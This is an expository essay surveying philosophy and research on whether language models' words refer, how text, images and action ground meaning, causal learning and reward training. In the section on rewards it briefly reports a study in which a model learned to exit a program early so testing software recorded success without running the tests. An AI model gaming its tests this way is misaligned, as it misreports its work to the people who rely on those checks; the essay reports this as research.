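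Kripke's aardvark example shows that deciding to use a name for something new can break the chain, but not that the chain needs an intention at every link. Names might keep their referents unless someone redirects them. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch have argued, against Kripke, that reference does not depend on deference to earlier users. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether such an intention is required, but warn against holding models to a stricter standard than children, who refer successfully without any explicit thought about their speech community.

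For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on how language models work:

- A tokeniser gives "bat" the same number whether it means the animal or the equipment.
- A transformer can process proteins or brain scans as readily as text, and nothing tells it which it is processing.
- Training rewards only the prediction of tokens.
- The program picks each output token partly at random.

The point about "bat" holds only for the input, because later layers take the context into account. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study in which BERT's vectors for ambiguous words formed separate clusters for separate senses. The range of data that transformers can process also doesn't show what one of them encodes after training on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a model asked for directions from Jackson Heights to New York University has no memories of either place. That claim is hard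 to reconcile with the geographical information that probes have recovered from Llama 2. But having information about a place isn't the same as intending to talk about it, so these replies leave the second premise unproven but don't show that it is false.

If a language model's outputs mean nothing, we need another explanation of how people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give them an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and true.

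The conclusion follows from the premises only if the necessary intentions must be the model's own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful. The photocopier has no intentions, but it preserves the meaning that Carson's intentions gave the original. Earlier intentions can therefore be enough, and the argument depends on how much a process can change a text before its meaning is lost.

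### From photocopiers to language models

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call their version of this view "bibliotechnism". If it is right, a model's words can have only derivative meaning, inherited from words that people wrote with beliefs and intentions of their own.

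Words can have derivative meaning without anyone supervising their production. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. But a language model writes sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald work up from simpler programs to show how these sentences might inherit meaning too.

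Several of these are n-gram models, which choose each word according to how often it followed the previous n − 1 words in a collection of text. When n is 1, the model ignores the previous words and draws each word at random from the collection. When n is 1,000, it has to match so much context that it copies text from the collection.

| Process | Do its names refer? | Do its sentences mean anything? |
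|---|---|---|
| Photocopier | Yes | Yes |
| n-gram model, n = 1,000 | Yes | Yes, because it copies them |
| n-gram model, n = 1 | Yes | No, even when one looks sensible by luck |
| n-gram model, n = 2 or 3 | Yes | Short phrases may, longer sentences probably not |
| Program that replaces the names in a sentence | Yes | Yes, even when nobody has written them before |
| Modern language model | Usually | Usually |

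A random draw of words may produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think each word inherits its meaning, but nothing in the process makes the words a statement. By contrast, the program that replaces names might turn the same sentence into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure.

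Grammatical structure isn't enough to bind words together, since a process can produce grammatical nonsense, such as a sentence about serving fighter hair into the blackmail. Lederman and Mahowald think intelligibility is the property that matters. A model trained on intelligible text nearly always produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. This suggests that the output's intelligibility depends on the input's, and they think this dependence binds the words together.

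Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* text would end up with the same settings as one trained on English and produce the same text. But English* speakers can understand both their own language and the model's output, so the example changes what the words mean while leaving them intelligible. An externalist would also expect this result, because people on Earth and Twin Earth have the same beliefs and say the same things about "water", yet their words refer to different liquids.

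### A name for something new

A photocopier can't refer to something that nobody has referred to before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Maximilien Robespierre, although probably nobody in the training data had used it for him.

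Lederman and Mahowald propose a second task that makes the problem harder. The model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so no earlier text could have referred to them. They report no results for this task, but assume that models can do it and consider what would follow.

A defender of bibliotechnism might look for the missing intentions in the people around the model, and they consider four possibilities:

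- **The raters in post-training.** Their preferences shape the model's answers, but models that have had no such training also seem to produce meaningful text, and could probably do the tasks well enough.
- **The designers.** A very precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended every reading to indicate one. But two teams might build the same model, one to calculate the probabilities of sentences and the other as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's words referred.
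- **The user.** Whoever writes the prompt may intend the new name to refer to the person described. But a random word generator could produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would seem to refer just as well.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer. But a reader can understand marks left by the wind as easily as a person's writing, so the view needs some other way to tell them apart.

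In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) favours an explanation based on design. He denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but thinks its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false. The example of the two teams counts against the design-based explanation only if we trust our intuitions about an unusual case. Someone who thinks purpose matters could accept that identical programs built for different purposes differ in whether their words refer.

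If none of these explanations works, the simplest one left is that the model itself intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. On Dennett's view, a form of interpretationism, a system has beliefs if attributing them to it helps to predict its behaviour, and the same test applies to intentions. So for an interpretationist, success at the task would be direct evidence that the model has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald say that for anyone else, the strength of the evidence depends on how much credence they give to interpretationism or a similar view.

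Suppose someone thinks interpretationism has a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, the model's success would raise her probability that it has intentions from 50% to 90%. If it is false, she puts that probability at 10% whether or not the model succeeds. Success therefore raises her overall probability from 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22 to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest testing the explanation on a model with a controlled training set, so that researchers can check whether the name already appears there with the same reference. Researchers could also copy the conversation as soon as the model has introduced the name and ask each copy who Starlight is. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre, so some copies might name one of them instead. If the copies gave different answers, the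 model had probably not settled on anyone when it coined the name, like the chatbot that plays twenty questions without choosing an object. The test needs a model that answers directly, because one that reasons in writing first may write down "Robespierre" and then look back at it.

An intervention would be more informative. Researchers could copy the model's activity at the new name, Starlight, from a conversation about Napoleon into the one about Robespierre. If later answers about Starlight's birthplace and death changed to match Napoleon's, the model would have an internal state that connects the name to a person and controls how it uses the name. An interpretationist could count this as evidence of an intention, but someone who thinks intentions require consciousness would not.

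### Reference without intentions

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to explain reference without appealing to the model's intentions. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argue that philosophers built theories of reference around human beings and should remove the parts that reflect only human psychology. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote the book's principle that a system can denote the "dominant causal source" of a set of information it received in training. If most of what a model learned under the name "Peano" goes back to Peano's life and work, the name refers to him, even if some of the information is false.

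The idea of a dominant source comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who used it to explain how a name's reference can change by mistake. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood and applied the name to the island. The island has since become the dominant source of the information people associate with the name, so the name now refers to the island. Polo meant to use the name as others did, so intending to follow existing usage doesn't guarantee that the reference stays the same.

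Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people share a name. Millions of men are called Muhammad, and the dominant source of a model's information under that name might be the boxer Muhammad Ali. By Cappelen and Dever's principle, a bank's chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would then be referring to the boxer. This objection assumes that the model keeps one store of information for each spelling, but its later layers can separate people with the same name. Even so, a bank customer's details may appear only in the prompt, so the principle would have to cover information that arrives after training.

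Their more serious objection is that every state of a model has causes, but an effect doesn't always represent its cause. A footprint, for example, doesn't refer to the boot that made it. The principle therefore needs something to distinguish reference from ordinary causation. Coelho Mollo and Millière use selection for this purpose in their theory of internal states.

Rhee accepts that a word's history can connect it to a thing, but thinks a causal chain on its own is too thin an account of reference, because it doesn't explain how a speaker or a model selects the right use of "Paris" in a given context. Rhee's referential profile is meant to explain this. It includes descriptions and distinctions, as well as the ability to accept corrections about a thing and carry on a conversation about it. Students who follow the same physics lecture may picture different things, yet they can identify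 the same quantities and answer the same questions. We can't inspect other people's thoughts, so we judge what they refer to from abilities like these.

Luke has hardly any profile of Peano but still refers to him, which is a problem for this account if reference requires a rich profile. Rhee could reply that Luke borrows the reference from people who know more. The chain and the profile may also explain different things. A chain can explain how "Paris" came to refer to a city, but several chains end in that spelling, so something has to determine which chain a particular use belongs to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think Sita's intention determines this for her use of "bat". In a model, the surrounding text and the internal states that respond to it might determine it.

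### Words that refer without a speaker

If a model's words refer but the model has no intentions, its sentences could still be true or false independently of their readers, so we could check its biography of Peano for mistakes. But nobody would have asserted the false sentences, and the model couldn't have lied in writing them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that if a model's outputs are not assertions, people can't learn from them the way they learn from testimony. Relying on the model might be more like relying on a thermometer, which is trustworthy if a dependable process produces its readings.

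If "I", "here" and "us" depend on a speaker's situation and intentions, they would have no clear referents in a model's output, even if "Peano" and "water" did. An ambiguous sentence might also have no definite meaning unless the context settled it.

Bender and Koller could accept that a language model's words refer to things, because they define meaning through communicative intent. When the octopus O sends a message about rope and coconuts, his words may refer to rope and coconuts, since A and B used them that way. But he still wouldn't know what either thing is, and his message wouldn't help A build a working catapult.

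Even if a language model's words refer to things, that is poor evidence that the model represents the world. If a program drew single words at random from a biography of Shakespeare, his name would refer to him whenever it came up, although nothing in the program represents who he was or what he wrote.

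## Do images, action and feedback change the answer?

Bender and Koller's octopus has only the messages on the cable. Developers of current assistants also train them on pictures, let them act through software tools and reward them for completing tasks. Pictures could give a model information about what things look like, actions about what happens when something changes, and rewards about whether an attempt worked.

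### Teaching colours and directions to a text model

Like the octopus in Michael's story, a model that already knows how colour words relate to one another might need only a few examples to connect them to colours. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested this with GPT-3 and four sizes of GPT-2, all trained only on text.

These models accept only text, so Patel and Pavlick wrote each colour as three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue, and each direction as a grid of 0s with a single 1. A 1 in the top right corner, for example, meant "northeast". In the harder of two tests, the model might be given labelled grids for north, east and northeast, then have to name the direction in a grid for south. For colours, the prompt gave 63 named examples, including six basic colours and many from one region, such as shades of red. The model then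 had to name colours outside that region.

GPT-3 had probably read tables of colour codes, so it might have answered from memory. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the labels. If someone points east and tells a lost hiker that it is north, she will infer that the opposite direction is south, because she relies on how the directions relate. They also tried random labels, which destroy those relations. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right.

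| Labels | Spatial terms, such as "left" | Compass directions | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| Rotated | 27% | 29% | 21% |
| Random | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Guessing among words of the right kind | 16% | 13% | under 1% |

Rotating the labels made almost no difference, but random labels cut accuracy by at least half. This is good evidence that GPT-3 used relations it had learned from text. The GPT-2 models did little or no better than guessing on directions.

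The scores are modest. Patel and Pavlick write that GPT-3 got over 40% of colours right, but their table gives 23%. The marking was also generous, since any part of the correct name counted. "Red" was a correct answer for "deep tuscan red", and because the prompt always included the basic colours, GPT-3 could get credit for "navy blue" by repeating "blue". Exact matches were rarer but followed the same pattern. A colour code is still text, and Patel and Pavlick doubt that numbers written as text could capture more complex visual input as well as they capture colour.

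### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text may form similar representations even if nobody connects the two. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Here, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same events.

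Their mathematical argument assumes that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share either. Two pictures then occur close together in time exactly as often as the two matching sentences. Huh and colleagues show that if networks learn to tell which observations occur close together, then under certain conditions the similarity between their vectors for a and b becomes

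similarity(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] + constant

where p(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring close together. The probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences, so both networks learn the same similarities.

To measure agreement between real networks, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar. They then found the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the share of these neighbours that match:

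score = (number of neighbours in both lists) / 10, averaged over all pictures

Identical arrangements would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better tended to score higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

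They also acknowledged that assuming one picture per sentence is unrealistic. A photograph cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no caption conveys everything about a solar eclipse. More detailed captions raised the score, as expected if missing information limits agreement.

### How far the agreement goes

Larger networks can appear more alike for reasons unrelated to the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that longer vectors raise some similarity scores by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which picture and used the resulting scores as a baseline. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared, but significant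 agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also question the nearest-neighbour comparison. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two photographs of cars may be neighbours because there are few other cars. In a much larger collection, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be another car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. When they searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

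The agreement between text and pictures stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at 1% of the items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently, though one of their results fits this less well. On a set of labelled photographs, text and vision models' agreement about similarities within a category reached 77–85% of the agreement between two vision models, compared with 51–58% for similarities across the whole set.

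They also found that recent language models that did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning no longer matched vision models more closely. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with vision models and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with Wikipedia's captions but 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after those descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length. But Herbst and colleagues again compared ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result does not answer the objection about detail.

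### Matching words to pictures without labels

In a restricted test, a system given text and unlabelled photographs can now connect the two to some extent, which Bender and Koller thought it ridiculous to expect. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reports a test in which a program matches a vision model's vectors to a text model's without any labelled pairs. With Balestriero and LeCun's own text model, the correct label was among the top five of 100 categories for 64% of pictures. The best earlier result with an ordinary language model of up to 8 billion parameters was 56%, and guessing would give 5%.

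This is far easier than counting the jumping dogs in a photograph, but it is evidence against the claim that text and unlabelled pictures contain nothing to connect them. Balestriero and LeCun train a model on pairs of observations of the same scene to predict one observation's vector from the other's. They prove that if the pairs are good enough, such networks learn the same representation from different kinds of data, apart from a rotation. In their experiments, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to reach the same agreement. However, ordinary text does not mark which passages describe the same scene.

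Two networks can have vectors that agree but use them differently. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used an intervention to test whether networks use them in the same way. For each word, they calculated the direction in a network's activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words to find a rotation that maps the directions in a text-only version of Llama to those in Qwen3-VL, which accepts pictures.

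Next, they subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant". They had used neither direction to find the rotation. When they rotated the result and added it to Qwen's activity for a photograph of a dog, Qwen reported an elephant. In pictures with a dog on each side, they could change one side at a time. Across four language models and many pairs of objects, Qwen named the new object only on the altered side in 92% of tests. A rotation fitted to scrambled words never worked.

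The match may have arisen because Qwen had trained on pictures paired with text, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test on networks that only sort photographs into 1,000 categories and have never processed text. The transferred direction raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold. In log odds, this was only 23% of the effect of the network's own direction. About two-thirds of the increase also went to related categories. Murphy and Brostow found no such match in vision networks trained without category labels, so the human-chosen categories may have supplied part of the structure.

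Text and pictures evidently share enough structure that learning one makes the other easier to learn. Pictures still add details that captions omit, and labelled pictures give examples of what a word applies to. Neither text nor pictures record what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

### Observing and intervening

Suppose low air pressure causes storms and also makes the needle of a barometer fall:

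needle ← pressure → storm

Pressure is low on 30% of days. The needle is low on 90% of those days and 10% of the others, while there is a storm on 80% of those days and 10% of the others. Someone who sees a low needle should infer that the pressure is probably low, which makes the probability of a storm about 0.66. If she pushes the needle down with her finger, she learns nothing about the pressure, so the probability of a storm is

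0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first probability as p(storm | needle low) and the second as p(storm | do(needle low)). The "do" means someone sets the needle from outside, which removes the arrow from pressure to needle.

Diaries that record only needles and storms, however many there are, aren't enough to tell this structure from one in which needles cause storms or one in which storms move needles. The three structures can produce the same records, but pushing the needle would not have the same effect in all of them.

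Most collections of text contain more than such records. One writer explains how a barometer works, and another reports that he pushed the needle down and the sky stayed clear. A predictor can learn from these passages that a low needle precedes a storm unless somebody has tampered with the needle. It learns this by ordinary conditioning on text, because the experiment is just another event described in the text.

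In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Matej Zečević and colleagues argue that a language model that answers causal questions correctly is reciting causal facts without understanding causation. They describe a "meta" causal model whose variables are statements about causes. On their account, a language model learns which of these statements go with which questions. Their tests suggested that the models of the time were weak even at reciting causal facts.

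If they are right, a model should have trouble with a causal relation that nobody has described. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested a related case in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They trained a network to imitate recordings of an expert who first changed some variables to see what they affected, then used the results to reach a goal. The network never acted during training, and the recordings left out every case in which one particular variable influenced another. Once it could act for itself, the network found this relation by experiment and used it.

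Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model could continue such a strategy in new cases after reading a few examples with explanations. Prediction alone can therefore teach a system how to find out about causes, not just causal facts. But the network learned by watching an expert intervene and had to intervene itself during the test, so the results do not show that a system can infer causes from correlations alone.

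### Mistaking one's own words for evidence

A predictor can go wrong when it starts to act if the people who wrote its training text had information that the predictor lacks. Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind explain this problem, which they call a delusion, in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

Suppose half of all patients with a certain fever have infection A and half have infection B. The training text contains notes by doctors who had seen a test result but left it out of their notes, and who named the correct infection 95% of the time. A model trained on this text writes a note about a new, untested patient. It should give each infection a probability of 0.5, so which one it names first is effectively a coin toss. Suppose it writes "A".

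In the training text, the word "A" was strong evidence of infection A, because a doctor had chosen it after seeing the test. If the model treats its own word as the same kind of evidence, Bayes' rule gives

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

The model has gone from even odds to near certainty without receiving any new information about the patient. It may now write that no further tests are necessary, as a doctor who knew the result might.

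The error also affects how the model uses real evidence. Suppose a drug for A helps 80% of patients who have A and 20% of those who have B, and this patient takes it and does not improve. The probability of A should fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The deluded model lowers it only from 0.95 to 0.83.

Ortega and colleagues correct this by treating the model's words as interventions. Let h be the hidden infection, a the model's word and o what happens afterwards. The two ways of updating are

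treating a as evidence: p(h | a, o) ∝ p(h) p(a | h) p(o | h, a)

treating a as an action: p(h | do(a), o) ∝ p(h) p(o | h, a)

The second leaves out p(a | h), the probability that a knowledgeable writer would have chosen that word, so writing "A" leaves the odds even, but the patient's response still changes them.

The encyclopedia network that Andreas trained also uses its own statements as evidence about their author. This does no harm, because the author exists only in the article, and keeping to one author makes the article consistent. But whether a patient has an infection doesn't depend on what the model writes, so a model that uses its own statements as evidence about the patient can produce a false diagnosis.

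Fixed documents don't teach a network to distinguish its own words from evidence, because someone else wrote every word in them. Ortega and colleagues show that a network can learn this distinction if it writes part of the text itself and an expert then shows what she would have written next. An expert who sees that the network guessed "A" would not continue as if a test had confirmed it. Lampinen's network avoided the problem because its recordings included the experiments through which the expert discovered the causal links.

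### What capable agents must have learned

Acting well in many situations may require a model of the environment. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They considered an agent that still makes nearly the best possible decisions after its environment changes, and showed how to work out the causes in that environment from the agent's decisions.

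A simple case has a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. She wants to take it if and only if it rains, so she should take it when the probability of rain exceeds 0.5. Someone tells her that a machine will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural probability of rain is r, the new probability is

q + (1 − q)r

Suppose she starts taking the umbrella when q passes 2/7. Solving 2/7 + (5/7)r = 0.5 gives r = 0.3, so we can infer from her choices that it naturally rains 30% of the time. Richens and Everitt use many such changes to recover the causal graph and its probabilities for everything that affects the outcome. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate.

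The theorem assumes that the agent learns what has changed and does well under a very wide range of changes. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the decision doesn't affect the conditions that determine how well it turns out. The umbrella example meets this last condition because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather.

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, drops that condition and considers agents whose actions change their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of what each action leads to stay fixed. The agent receives goals made up of many steps and must satisfy

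p(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × p(best possible agent succeeds)

for every goal up to a certain length, where δ is the largest failure rate allowed.

The agent's choices can reveal probabilities in its environment. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent can aim for the door to open either at most k times or more than k times in the next 100 pulls. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high, switching at about 70. An observer who varies k can estimate the probability from that switch, and goals that cover more pulls give better estimates. The paper also proves that the method fails for agents that pursue only immediate results, since they can choose well without knowing the exact probabilities.

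Neither theorem applies directly to a text predictor. During pretraining, a network has no goals in an environment and its output doesn't affect one. Text also rarely reveals the complete state of a situation. And a low penalty on ordinary text doesn't imply near-optimal choices for every goal or after every change. The taxi network trained on shortest routes was very good at that task, but random detours ruined its performance, so it lacked the general competence that the theorems require.

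An assistant that uses tools comes closer to meeting the theorems' conditions, because its actions have consequences and users give it many different goals. But success on a set of tasks is much weaker than a bound on failure across all goals. The theorems also don't establish how a network stores the information that an observer can extract from its choices. A huge table of the right choice for every goal would meet the same conditions, although it would contain no separate state for the lever.

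### What a reward depends on

Pretraining rewards a network for matching what people wrote. When developers train it on coding tasks with tests, a computer runs the program it writes and checks the result. Suppose the task is to identify leap years. Many people believe that 1900 was one, and a network trained to predict their writing might score better by repeating the mistake. A test that checks 1900 against the calendar rule will reject a program that makes this mistake, whatever people believe. The network also receives the result of running its code, which is information that Bender and Koller withheld in their Java example.

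In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported the results of rewarding a pretrained model for correct answers to mathematical problems and for code that passed tests, without first giving it examples of worked reasoning. The model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a difficult mathematics competition.

However, the reward depends on the test, which may differ from the task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that one of their models learned to end a program early so that the testing software recorded a success without running the tests properly. Theories that base content on selection would have to account for this, because training selected whatever internal states helped to get the reward. Those states could concern correct code or only the weaknesses of the tests.

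### New abilities or better use of old ones

Reward training can only reinforce answers that a network already produces at least occasionally. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem in 2% of attempts. The probability that it succeeds at least once in 256 attempts is

1 − 0.98^256 ≈ 0.99

If training raises its success rate to 90%, users will see a great improvement, although the model could already find the solution.

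Yang Yue and colleagues compared models in this way in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the models choose good solutions more often but narrowed the range of solutions they tried. Lucky guesses may explain some of the original models' successes in mathematics, but the pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests.

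*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, supports the same view. Rewarding one version of Qwen at random raised its score on a mathematics test by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. The effect largely disappeared in other families of models, so it is evidence about Qwen more than about language models in general.

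Other experiments found abilities that seem to be new. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks. *ProRL* (2025) reports that it solved some kinds of problem that the original model failed at no matter how many attempts it had. Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented operations on strings of letters so that they could control what a model knew beforehand. They taught it the operations one at a time, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. It could then combine more than two, which it had never done in training.

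Combining known operations can make a model more capable without giving it a new representation of anything in the world. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Constantin Venhoff and colleagues left a pretrained model's settings unchanged but shifted its internal activity at about 12% of tokens, using a model trained to reason to determine when each kind of step was needed. In the best case, this closed 91% of the gap between the two models on mathematical problems. Most of the necessary steps must therefore have already been available in the pretrained model.

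The 2026 studies of assistants' characters and of tracking objects in stories also suggest that these representations come mainly from pretraining. When Koepke and colleagues excluded models with further training, the remaining recent models still did not follow the earlier trend towards closer agreement with vision. But none of these studies isolates the effect of training with rewards from real tasks. The experiments that do isolate it mostly involve mathematics, code and puzzles, where pretraining text already describes the rules. A network that spends a long time operating unfamiliar machinery would be more likely to form a representation that its training text could not have supplied.
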